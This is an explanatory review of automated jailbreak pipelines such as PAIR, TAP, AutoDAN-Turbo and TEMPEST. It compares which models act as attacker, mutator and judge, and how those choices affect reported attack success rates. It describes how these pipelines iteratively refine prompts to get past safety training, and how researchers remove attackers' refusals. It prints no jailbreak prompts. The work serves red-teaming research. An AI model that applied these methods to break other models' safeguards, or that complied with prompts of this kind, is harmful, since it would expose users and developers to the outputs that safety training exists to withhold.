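# Which models published automated jailbreak pipelines use as attacker, mutator and judge

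## The three model roles in an automated jailbreak pipeline

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. Developers train models before release to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence and the like, but some wordings still get past this training. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) counts a prompt as a jailbreak for a given request only if the model then provides the information requested, so a willing answer about something else does not count.

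Researchers look for jailbreaks to find weaknesses that developers can then fix, a practice usually called red teaming. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes it as a controlled process that model developers typically run themselves. People first did this by hand. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) points out that writing prompts manually takes expertise and time, that one writer's habits leave gaps, and that new model versions arrive faster than people can write prompts for them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations that may arise once a model is deployed.

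Yu and colleagues tested 77 handwritten prompt templates that people had posted online, each with 100 harmful questions, on three target models. For two of the models, at least one template worked for every question. For the third, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, no template worked for 46 of the questions, and they first ran their automated search on those 46.

### The search loop

A jailbreak pipeline is a program that searches automatically for prompts that make a target model comply with requests it should refuse. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built one of the plainest, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It goes round four steps:

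1. The attacker, a language model, receives standing instructions that contain the harmful request, together with a record of all earlier prompts, replies and verdicts. It returns a new candidate prompt and a short assessment of how the prompt improves on the last one.
2. The target, the model under test, receives the candidate prompt and nothing else. It returns a reply, which Chao and colleagues cap at 150 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
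3. The judge receives the prompt and the reply, and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for none.
4. On a 1 the program stops and outputs the prompt. On a 0 it adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the record, and the attacker goes again.

Only the attacker has a memory here. The target meets each prompt as the opening of a fresh conversation, however many attempts came before.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, uses the same loop but refines several prompts at once. The attacker writes four variants of each prompt, and a second model, the evaluator, discards any that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request. The rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores each reply from 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as a jailbreak, and the program keeps at most the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. The evaluator is therefore called more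 often than the target, because it checks every variant as well as every reply.

Some automated methods have no attacker model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common baseline, swaps individual tokens in a prompt using gradients computed from the target's parameters, so it needs access to them. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG had a budget of about 256,000 queries per request. Pipelines built on language models use tens or hundreds, and they work on targets whose parameters are secret.

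### Attacker and mutator

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model uses the target's replies to write new prompts. If the target refuses, the text of the refusal is added to the attacker's history, so the next prompt can respond to it.

A mutator rewrites existing prompts without conversing with the target. GPTFUZZER, which is based on a software-testing technique called fuzzing, starts with a pool of human-written templates. The program picks a template, has the mutator write a variant, inserts the harmful question into it and sends the result to the target. If the judge finds a jailbreak, the program adds the variant to the pool; otherwise it discards the variant. The mutator never receives the target's replies. They affect only which templates it is given, because they determine which variants join the pool and the program picks templates that have worked well more often.

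*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a mutator to produce variety instead. The program keeps a grid of prompts, with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. It draws a prompt from the grid, picks a different cell, and has the mutator rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. A judge then compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

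Researchers do not always distinguish the attacker from the mutator. Lin and colleagues, for example, classify the search operation of PAIR, TAP and GPTFUZZER as mutation by a language model. The difference matters when choosing a model, because an attacker has to follow a lengthening exchange, interpret a refusal and return its answer in a fixed format several times in a row, while a mutator has to rewrite one text well.

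### In-loop judge and final scorer

Judges do two jobs. An in-loop judge steers or stops the search, and a final scorer produces the published success rate after the search ends. Papers often use the same model for both.

Rainbow Teaming almost fully separates the model that guides the search from the models that measure its success. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters makes the comparisons during the search, while the published success rates come from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. However, Llama Guard's scores also influence which cells of the grid the program tries to fill next. In the July 2024 version of PAIR, Llama Guard both determines when the search stops and supplies the success rate. In TAP, GPT-4 does both, though Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies themselves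 as a check.

Mazeika and colleagues object to scoring a method with the same metric it optimised. They found this practice in several earlier papers and think it invites substantial gaming. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks. If these errors were independent, a search with 90 tries would end in a false success for about 60% of requests, since 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6. A separate scorer would catch many of these false successes, provided it did not make the same mistakes.

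In practice, a judge's errors are not independent, and it seldom misclassifies a flat refusal as a jailbreak. PAIR recorded no successes on 100 requests against Anthropic's Claude 2.1, so Llama Guard classified none of the roughly 9,000 replies as jailbroken. The risk of false positives is probably greater with targets that partly comply and so produce many borderline replies.

A pipeline can also use the same model for more than one purpose. In Rainbow Teaming, the same Llama 2 model is both mutator and judge. In TAP's experiments, Vicuna-13B, an open model, is the attacker throughout and also one of the targets.

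### Success rate and query budget

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge records at least one success within the query budget. The query budget is the maximum number of prompts a pipeline may send to the target for one request. In symbols, ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where n is the number of requests and sᵢ is 1 if the judge records a success on request i within the budget and 0 otherwise.

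Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found the measure in 66. Researchers calculate it differently, though. Mazeika and colleagues divide by the number of test prompts rather than requests, and Samvelyan and colleagues divide by the number of prompts in the finished grid. A request that first succeeds on the 50th attempt counts as a full success under the definition above, but has a 2% success rate if every attempt counts separately.

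The number of attempts alone can change the ASR substantially. Using the human-written templates against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Yu and colleagues got answers to 20% of the questions with the best template, 47% with the best five, and 54% with all 77. The ASR also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues gave the same 520 replies from a Llama 3 model to several automated judges, and one counted 1.9% of them as successes while another counted 7.7%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the reply could change the ASR by up to 30% with the phrase-matching judges used in earlier work.

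Chao and colleagues run PAIR with 30 parallel streams, each a separate conversation of at most three steps, so one request can use up to 90 prompts. Each step calls the attacker, the target and the judge once. A request can therefore take up to 270 calls, and their full set of 100 requests can take up to 27,000.

The search stops early when it succeeds, so the number of prompts depends on the target. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88 requests after 10 queries on average; if the other 12 ran to the limit, the target answered about 1,960 prompts. Against Llama 2, it succeeded on only 4, after 56 queries on average, which gives about 8,860 prompts on the same assumption. The more robust target thus takes more than four times as many prompts to test, and the attacker and judge must each be called as many times. Each call adds a fee if those two models are rented, or takes hardware and time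 if they are run locally, so a choice of attacker that makes little difference for one prompt matters over nine thousand.

### Open-weight models, hosted models and snapshots

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, keep them and run the model locally. A hosted model is reachable only through its provider's interface. Many of the papers call models such as Llama 2 "open source", but Lin and colleagues reserve that term for models whose makers also release the training data, code and logs. A model with downloadable weights still counts as open-weight when researchers run it through a commercial service, because others could download the same weights and repeat the work. Chao and colleagues, for example, used public interfaces for all their experiments, including those on open-weight models.

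Providers update hosted models and mark dated versions, or snapshots, with a suffix, so gpt-4-0613 is the GPT-4 of 13 June 2023. The suffix matters because a template can work on one snapshot and fail on another. Yu and colleagues report one that worked on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 but failed on the next snapshot, which they print as 0631, evidently a slip for 0613. A reworked version succeeded on both.

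The same short name can refer to different model versions, sometimes within a single paper. Chao and colleagues use "GPT-4" in their list of targets for gpt-4-0125-preview, the January 2024 snapshot. In their comparison of candidate judges, they use "GPT-4" for gpt-4-0613 and call the January 2024 snapshot "GPT-4-Turbo".

Chao and colleagues report a 48% success rate for PAIR against "GPT-4", while Mehrotra and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline for TAP, report 60%. Little can be concluded about GPT-4 from this gap, because the two studies used different target snapshots, attackers (Mixtral and Vicuna, respectively), judges (Llama Guard and GPT-4) and sets of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on mismatched comparisons like this one.

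### The model families

A handful of model families recur in research on automated jailbreaks.

| Model | Developer | First release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LMSYS, an academic group with its roots at UC Berkeley, which built it on Meta's Llama | March 2023 | Open |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI, a French company | December 2023 | Open |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | Open |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | Open |
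| Gemma | Google | February 2024 | Open |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022, in ChatGPT; March 2023 for developers, as GPT-3.5-Turbo | Closed (hosted) |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Closed (hosted) |

The papers used model versions from 2023 and 2024, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Chao and colleagues chose Mixtral as the best open model then available. Gemma came out after PAIR, TAP and GPTFUZZER first appeared, and was used in later work. The other models matter here because the founding papers used them, and the success rates in those papers apply to particular combinations of attacker or mutator, target and judge.

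## Which models are used as attacker, and the reasons given

The first version of PAIR, from October 2023, used Vicuna-13B-v1.5 as its attacker. Chao and colleagues wanted a model that would learn from the record of earlier attempts and adapt its prompts, but they considered only Llama 2 and Vicuna, the two open models researchers mostly used at the time.

Chao and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring Vicuna as PAIR's attacker. First, PAIR has to explain the task to its attacker at some length, because general-purpose models are not trained to test other models. It does this in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and Chao and colleagues held that only open models let users change it. Second, they found that Llama 2 often refused even harmless requests, while Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, wrote as well and was much less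 restrained.

The argument about system prompts fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Chao and colleagues list system prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as targets, and they also ran PAIR with GPT-3.5 as the attacker. It did worse than Vicuna, but a hosted model could evidently take the role. Detailed instructions also seem to matter less than Chao and colleagues suppose. When they removed the worked examples from the attacker's instructions, success against Google's PaLM-2 fell only from 72% to 70%, though the average number of queries rose from 14.6 to 21.3. Mehrotra and colleagues found a similar pattern in TAP with GPT-4-Turbo as the target, where simpler instructions lowered success from 84% to 82% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 35.

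The argument about refusals is more convincing, although Chao and colleagues support it with an example rather than a count. It fits Llama 2's behaviour as a target. This version of PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Llama 2 and on all of them against Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's extensive safety training may explain its resistance. The same training probably makes a model reluctant to help jailbreak others. If so, a good attacker is likely to be a model that is easy to jailbreak, and Vicuna was the easiest of the seven targets.

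### TAP and the three selection criteria

TAP followed in December 2023 with Vicuna-13B-v1.5 as its attacker, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe as "identical to PAIR's default". They ran PAIR as a baseline with the same attacker and evaluator, so a difference in success rate should come mainly from how the two programs search. They tried several evaluators but no other attacker, and left tuning the choice of attacker to future work.

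The two attackers may still have differed in top-p, a setting that restricts each choice of token to the likeliest candidates, up to a given total probability. A low value leaves little variety. Chao and colleagues set it to 0.9 to encourage varied prompts, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues report 0.1 for TAP. Such a low value would be odd for TAP, which asks the attacker for four variants of each prompt, so it may be a misprint. If 0.1 is correct, the comparison changed top-p as well as the search method, because Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR with its original settings.

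TAP's appendix gives the clearest general statement of what an attacker needs. Mehrotra and colleagues want both the attacker and the evaluator to give "meaningful responses when provided with complex conversation histories". They also don't want the attacker to "refuse to generate prompts" for harmful requests, or the evaluator to "refuse to give an assessment" of harmful text. They present these requirements as intuitions and do not test them separately.

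PAIR adds a requirement about format, which gives three criteria for an attacker:

- It must not refuse the task.
- It must be able to follow a long conversation history.
- It must return its output in a fixed format.

TAP's evaluator has to meet similar demands, and TAP used GPT-4, a hosted model with extensive safety training, for that role. Safety training evidently did not rule a model out for judging. Refusals may be a bigger obstacle for a model that writes the prompts than for one that only rates them.

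### How well Vicuna followed a conversation

Vicuna only partly met the second criterion. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the prompts PAIR's attacker wrote had drifted from the original request. An off-topic prompt in the history also made the next one more likely to be off-topic. Because PAIR starts its parallel streams from the same instructions, many streams began with nearly the same idea.

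TAP's filter for off-topic prompts compensates for this, since it also keeps them out of the attacker's history. When Mehrotra and colleagues turned the filter off, the success rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. A more capable attacker might have needed less filtering, but they used Vicuna as the attacker in every experiment, so they did not test this.

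PAIR requires less of its attacker than Chao and colleagues' description of an ideal attacker suggests. In their tests on GPT-3.5, jailbreaks were most likely at the first or second prompt of a conversation, with diminishing returns after that. In conversations of more than 50 steps, the model could get stuck repeating itself. They therefore limited each stream to three steps, so the attacker has to make sense of at most two earlier attempts. In longer runs, the program drops the oldest turns so that the history fits within the attacker's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in.

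### Why running a model locally helps with format

PAIR's attacker has to label its assessment and its new prompt so that the program can send only the prompt to the target. If the attacker leaves out a label or adds a remark at the end, the program may send the wrong text or find nothing to send. The format would be simpler without the assessment, but the assessment appears to help the search. When Chao and colleagues removed it, the success rate against PaLM-2 fell from 72% to 56%.

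A language model generates each token as a continuation of the text so far. Someone who runs the model locally can therefore write the first few characters of its reply, so that it carries on in the right format, and can stop it as soon as the format is complete. Chao and colleagues did both with open models. They could not start the reply for a closed model, and GPT-3.5 tended to fill in the assessment on the first turn, when there was no earlier attempt to assess.

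In the first version of the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues say that neither technique was available for closed models. In the July 2024 revision, they mention only the inability to start the reply. The interface matters more than who owns the hardware. Chao and colleagues ran their open models through public interfaces too, so those interfaces must have given them enough control. Hosted models have also come to offer more control over their output. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI introduced a setting that makes its models reply in JSON, the data format PAIR uses. Formatting was therefore a stronger reason to use open models when PAIR first appeared than it is now.

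### PAIR's move from Vicuna to Mixtral

The July 2024 revision made Mixtral 8x7B Instruct the main attacker because it was the best open model available. The 2023 paper had not cited general capability as a reason, and had chosen Vicuna because it allowed access to the system prompt and rarely refused.

The older arguments survive as explanations for a result. Chao and colleagues were surprised in 2023 that Vicuna did better than GPT-3.5, which was stronger on standard benchmarks, and they offered three possible causes:

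- Vicuna lacked some of GPT-3.5's safeguards.
- Its Llama 2 base might have made it follow the system prompt more faithfully.
- They had more control over the format of its output.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (September 2025) reprints the later comparison, which includes Mixtral. It keeps the points about safeguards and format but drops the one about Llama 2, which would not have applied to Mixtral because Mistral did not build that model on Llama. It also adds a practical reason to stay with Vicuna, which is much smaller than Mixtral and so suits researchers with limited computing power. Its attackers are still the three from PAIR's revision, so it is weak evidence of which models researchers were choosing by that date.

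In an appendix to the revision, Chao and colleagues keep a set of results with Vicuna instead of Mixtral as the attacker, on 50 requests from AdvBench, an earlier collection of harmful requests. The success rates match those of the 2023 version, but the column headed PaLM-2 in 2023 is headed Gemini in the revision, with the same 72% success rate and 14.6 queries. One of the headings is presumably a mistake. Anyone quoting a PAIR result therefore has to check the attacker as well as the version of the paper. In TAP, "PAIR's default" still means Vicuna.

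### Gemma and Llama 3 in AutoDAN-Turbo

By October 2024, there were more open models to choose from. In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a pipeline that builds a library of strategies as it runs and reuses those that worked. They tested one version with Gemma-1.1-7B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with about 7 billion parameters, and another with Llama-3-70B, which is roughly ten times as large.

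In both versions, the attacker model is also the strategy summariser. It compares two earlier attempts, one of which scored higher, and writes a short description of what made the difference. The program stores this description and offers it to the attacker when a target later gives a similar reply. Gemma scores the replies in both versions, which Liu and colleagues say keeps the experiments consistent. In the smaller version, the same 7-billion-parameter model writes the prompts, scores the replies and summarises what worked.

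Liu and colleagues give no reason for choosing either attacker. They present Llama 3 as the larger alternative, and it raised the average success rate by little more than one percentage point. They may have favored a small model because of the number of calls. Their learning stage covers 400 requests in five rounds, with up to 150 attempts per request in each round, so the attacker might write up to 300,000 prompts before the final evaluation.

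The three criteria also apply differently to AutoDAN-Turbo. Its attacker works from the request and a few strategies selected by the program, so it depends less on following a long exchange. It is mainly the summariser that has to follow a fixed format, because the program files its descriptions in the library. AutoDAN-Turbo also sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for all its models, while PAIR and TAP set it to one for the attacker. Variety in AutoDAN-Turbo therefore has to come from changes in the strategies rather than random variation in the attacker's wording.

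### How well refusals explain the choices

AutoDAN-Turbo also provides evidence on PAIR's argument for rejecting Llama 2. To test whether a strategy library built with one attacker would help others, Liu and colleagues first ran the whole pipeline with Llama-2-7B-chat, which produced 21 strategies. They then gave this library to seven attackers, including Llama 2 in three sizes and the hosted Gemini Pro. With the library held fixed, the smallest Llama 2 was the weakest attacker against six of the seven targets, but it still worked as an attacker. Its caution at most made it less effective, and the size of that effect may depend on how the pipeline presents the task.

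The same paper includes figures, largely from the benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, for how often models comply with harmful requests that contain no jailbreak at all. They offer a rough measure of how restrained each candidate attacker was:

| Model | Complied with direct harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B and 70B | 2.8% each |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, June 2023 snapshot | 21.3% |
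| Mistral Small, the name under which Mistral first served Mixtral | 47.3% |

The figures support the choice of Vicuna over Llama 2 and suggest that Mixtral was even less restrained. They fit less well with the explanation that Vicuna did better than GPT-3.5 because it lacked GPT-3.5's safeguards, since Vicuna complied with direct requests slightly less often. Control over format therefore looks like the stronger of the two explanations that remain in the later version. This evidence is indirect, though, because answering a harmful question is a different task from writing test prompts for another model, and GPT-3.5 may have refused the latter more often.

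### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek in TEMPEST

TEMPEST (Zhou and Arel, 2025) uses a hosted attacker, which *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reports was GPT-4. The attacker has to keep track of more than in PAIR, because it must keep a conversation of several turns coherent while the program explores several branches of it in parallel. A strong general model is a natural choice for this. GPT-4's ability to fill the role is further evidence that safety training does not by itself disqualify a hosted model.

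For the December 2025 replication, Young replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Young justifies the substitution by calling the model "comparable to the GPT-4 attacker in the original work", and names the substitution and a wider range of targets as the key differences from the original.

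The results don't show whether the two attackers are comparable, because Young's ten targets include none of the original three. This matters because one of the study's main questions is whether TEMPEST still works on newer models. Young uses the original success rates of 97% to 100% as a baseline and treats a drop of more than 10 percentage points as a sign of better safety. Six of the new targets scored between 96% and 100%, and four between 42% and 78%. The high scores show that the pipeline still works with its new attacker, but the low scores are harder to interpret because GPT-4 might have done better or worse against the same targets, and because Young allowed six branches instead of the original five.

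Comparisons among the ten targets do not have this problem, because the attacker is the same throughout. For example, Young tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with and without extended reasoning, and the success rate was 97% without it and 42% with it. The choice of attacker cannot explain that gap unless DeepSeek is unusually poor at attacking reasoning models.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was also the study's main evaluator and one of its ten targets. Young recognises that using one model as both attacker and evaluator could introduce bias, and added Llama-Guard-3 as a second evaluator. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the target, the same model still wrote the prompts, answered them and gave the main verdict.

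It is also unclear where the attacker ran. Young reached the models through Ollama, a program for running language models, with some requests routed to a cloud service, and the attacker's name in the paper has a cloud suffix. But Young also says the environment had no external network access during the attacks, which is difficult to reconcile with a cloud-hosted attacker. Other researchers can download the weights and run the model, but it needs far more hardware than Vicuna. Mehrotra and colleagues ran all their TAP experiments on a machine with a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, and thought a smaller one would be enough.

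### Whether large open models have taken over

Attackers have tended to become larger, though not steadily.

| Pipeline | Date | Attacker | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, first version | October 2023 | Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 13 billion | Open |
| TAP | December 2023 | Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 13 billion | Open |
| PAIR, revision | July 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 47 billion | Open |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | October 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-it or Llama-3-70B | 7 or 70 billion | Open |
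| TEMPEST | 2025 | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Closed (hosted) |
| TEMPEST replication | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | Open |

One replication does not establish that models like DeepSeek-V3.1 have generally replaced Vicuna and Mixtral, but it does show that choosing an attacker has become easier in one respect. In 2023, researchers who wanted control over the attacker had to use a model weaker than the best hosted ones. By late 2025, Young could assume that an open-weight model would substitute for GPT-4.

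The explanations for the choice of attacker have become shorter. Chao and colleagues argued for their first attacker and tested an alternative. Mehrotra and colleagues kept that attacker as a default but described in general terms what the role requires. Liu and colleagues compared many attackers without saying why they had picked their main two, and Young cited similarity to an earlier model. This may be because authors now have a wider choice of capable models and no longer need to explain how an attacker could be found at all. But shorter explanations make the success rates harder to interpret, because readers cannot tell whether a model was the best of several candidates or just the one at hand.

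Both early papers also suggested using fine-tuned models. Chao and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a model on the collected output of red-teaming runs to serve as PAIR's attacker, and Mehrotra and colleagues thought that custom fine-tuned models might improve TAP. All the attackers in the table are general-purpose models.

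## What changes when the attacker model is replaced

To measure how much the attacker contributes, researchers have to keep the target, judge, requests and query budget fixed. Chao and colleagues did this in the July 2024 revision of PAIR, running three attackers against Vicuna-13B on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

| Attacker | Success rate | Average queries per success |
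|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

The query averages cover only successful requests, so they understate the difference in effort. If every failed request used all 90 prompts, the target answered about 1,960 prompts from Mixtral, 3,540 from Vicuna and 4,760 from GPT-3.5.

Some of the difference in success rates may be chance. If the three runs are treated as independent samples, the 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, but the 9-point gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 is only about one and a half. Chao and colleagues also report a second run of Mixtral attacking Vicuna, apparently with the same settings, which reached 93% with 13.0 queries per success. They don't explain why it differs from the first run by 5 points, which is half of Mixtral's lead over Vicuna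 as an attacker.

The second run was the baseline for a test of the attacker's instructions. Removing the worked examples lowered Mixtral's success rate from 93% to 76%, a bigger drop than replacing Mixtral with Vicuna caused. In the first version of PAIR, with Vicuna as attacker and PaLM-2 as target, the same change lowered the success rate by only two points. The ranking of the three attackers may therefore depend on the instructions as well as on the models.

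### Why PAIR's experiment cannot explain GPT-3.5's result

Chao and colleagues list GPT-3.5 as the largest of the three attackers, with 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI published that figure for GPT-3 and has not disclosed the size of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They attribute GPT-3.5's last place to its safety training and to having less control over its output format.

GPT-3.5 differed from the other two attackers in both format control and willingness, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The openings that Chao and colleagues wrote for the open models' replies may also have made those models less likely to refuse, because a model continuing a half-written answer has less opportunity to decline. If so, format control and willingness partly overlap as causes.

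The published comparison doesn't test Vicuna without the prepared opening, so it doesn't show how much the formatting help affected the results. It also doesn't report how often GPT-3.5 refused and how often it gave malformed replies. The only target is the same model as one of the attackers, and it was the easiest to jailbreak of the seven that Chao and colleagues tested.

### GPT-4 as attacker in JailTrickBench

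GPT-3.5 did better than Vicuna as the attacker in a later experiment. Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) tested four attackers in *Bag of Tricks* as part of JailTrickBench, their benchmark of how implementation details affect jailbreak results. They scored the replies in two ways. The first counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and the second asks GPT-4 whether the reply is a jailbreak.

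| Attacker | Success by refusal phrases | Success by GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 16% | 8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 30% |

The target was probably Llama-2-7B, since Vicuna's two scores match the ones Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for PAIR against that model. They call the Llama 2 attacker Llama-2-7B in one sentence and Llama-2-13B in the next.

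Llama 2 ranks second among the attackers when success is measured by the absence of refusal phrases, but last when the GPT-4 judge scores the responses. The most likely explanation is that it wrote mostly harmless prompts, which the target answered without refusing and without giving anything harmful. Checking only for refusal phrases can therefore overstate the effectiveness of an attacker that avoids its task.

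Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better attackers. GPT-4's result supports this, because it leads by a wide margin on both measures. The evidence that GPT-3.5 is a better attacker than Vicuna is weaker. All the percentages are multiples of two, which suggests a set of 50 requests. If so, the GPT-4 judge counted only four more successes for GPT-3.5 than for Vicuna. In a separate test of PAIR's query budget, the success rate under the same judge varied between 4% and 16%, with no trend as the budget rose from 20 to 100 prompts. A larger budget should not make a search less successful, so differences of this size are probably noise.

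Another of their experiments suggests that the attacker's effect depends heavily on the target. Xu and colleagues combined weak and strong settings for PAIR and ran them against three targets of increasing robustness. The normal setting used Vicuna-13B with 60 queries, and the strongest used GPT-4 with 100. On AdvBench, judged by GPT-4, the results were:

| Target | Vicuna-13B as attacker | GPT-4 as attacker |
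|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, no safety instructions | 76% | 92% |
| Vicuna-13B, with safety instructions | 18% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B, with safety instructions | 0% | 0% |

The query budget changed along with the attacker, but probably explains little of the rise from 18% to 80%, because raising Vicuna's budget from 20 to 60 queries had added only two percentage points. GPT-4 made a very large difference against the middle target, but there was little room for improvement against the weakest, and neither attacker had any real success against the most robust. A comparison on one target, such as PAIR's, can therefore make the choice of attacker look more or less important than it generally is.

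Young's replication of TEMPEST replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1 but also changed the targets and the branch limit, so it gives no estimate of the effect of replacing the model alone.

### Whether stored strategies make the attacker matter less

AutoDAN-Turbo's library of stored strategies might make up for a weaker attacker, since the model doesn't have to generate an approach from scratch. The main results seem to support this. Liu and colleagues report success rates on HarmBench requests, averaged over eight targets, of 56.4% with Gemma-7B as attacker and 57.7% with Llama-3-70B. Gemma-7B did better on three of the targets.

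Two details weaken the comparison. Liu and colleagues changed the attacker and the strategy summariser together, so each attacker used a strategy library the same model had written. Gemma's library held 73 strategies and Llama 3's held 56. The paper also gives two figures for Gemma against GPT-4-Turbo, 83.8% in the main results and 73.8% in a later table. With the lower figure, the average gap between the two attackers would be about 2.5 points instead of 1.3.

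The test in which seven attackers used Llama 2's fixed library separates the attacker's effect from the summariser's. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, the attackers scored between 27.5% and 33.8%, and the hosted Gemini Pro scored highest.

That narrow range is not typical. Against Gemini Pro as target, the same attackers scored between 48.0% and 64.4%, and against Gemma between 41.4% and 62.8%. The second range is slightly wider than the spread in PAIR's experiment, which had no library. Averaging the published results over all seven targets gives a clearer picture of each attacker:

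| Attacker | Average with fixed library | Average when the library could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Pro (hosted) | 49.1% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 49.7% | 51.6% |

With the fixed library, the four attackers outside the Llama 2 family are within 1.4 points of one another, although they include a 7-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model and a hosted model. The three Llama 2 models are well behind, and the largest does worse than Llama-3-8B. Model family evidently matters a good deal in this pipeline, while size matters little. Llama 2 was older and unusually cautious, and either could explain the gap.

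Letting the library grow widened the gap between the best and worst attackers from about 12 points to about 15. Llama-2-7B added no strategies for any target, while the other attackers added 2 to 14 per target. On these seven targets, Gemma and Llama-3-70B each scored 3.6 points higher with their own libraries than with the fixed one from Llama 2.

Stored strategies may well reduce the advantage of a large attacker over a small one. Confirming this would require running the same seven attackers without any library, which Liu and colleagues did not do in their transfer test. The library clearly does not make all attackers equally effective.

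### Attackers with their refusals removed

Older and more cautious models tend to do worse in these experiments, but it is unclear whether capability or willingness is responsible. Models with safety training usually refuse to take part in red teaming, which confined earlier studies to attackers with light safety training, such as Vicuna and Mixtral. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned 22 open-weight models not to refuse, then used them as attackers.

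The study covered more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, with 29 different targets. Each pair was tested with up to four published pipelines, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. A classifier that took no part in the search scored every reply afterwards. Most of the analysis uses each pair's highest success rate across the pipelines.

Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on this exam. They give the rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings agreed perfectly, as above 0.88 in the introduction and above 0.84 in the results.

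The target's capability works the other way. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues related success to the gap between the two models' exam scores, and they took the median of these fits to make forecasts:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79, where δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

Here a is the attacker's exam score and t is the target's, both as fractions, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Using the logit keeps the predicted success rate between 0 and 1. For the best attacker, which scored about 0.62 on the exam, the formula predicts a success rate of roughly 68% against a target that scores 0.40, 31% against a target with the same score as the attacker, and 9% against a target that scores 0.80.

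The four earliest Llama models do not fit this pattern as targets, because they resisted attack much better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to Meta's safety training. The researchers excluded these four models from the fit for targets but kept every attacker, even though Llama 2 was one of the families they drew on. This suggests that Llama 2's poor performance as an attacker in other experiments came in large part from its caution, since it is no longer an obvious exception once its refusals are removed.

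Each attacker also served as its own in-loop judge, so a more capable attacker had a more capable judge too. Panfilov and colleagues tested the judge's effect by running PAIR with two fixed attackers and changing only the judge. The success rate over 25 attempts hardly changed, so the attacker probably accounts for most of the trend.

If attackers matter this much, published rankings of pipelines may partly reflect which models the pipelines use. Crescendo, a multi-turn pipeline, originally used GPT-4 as its attacker, and its reported results were strong. Panfilov and colleagues found that with the same open attackers and query budget as PAIR and TAP, it did worse than both overall. They think GPT-4 explains its original success.

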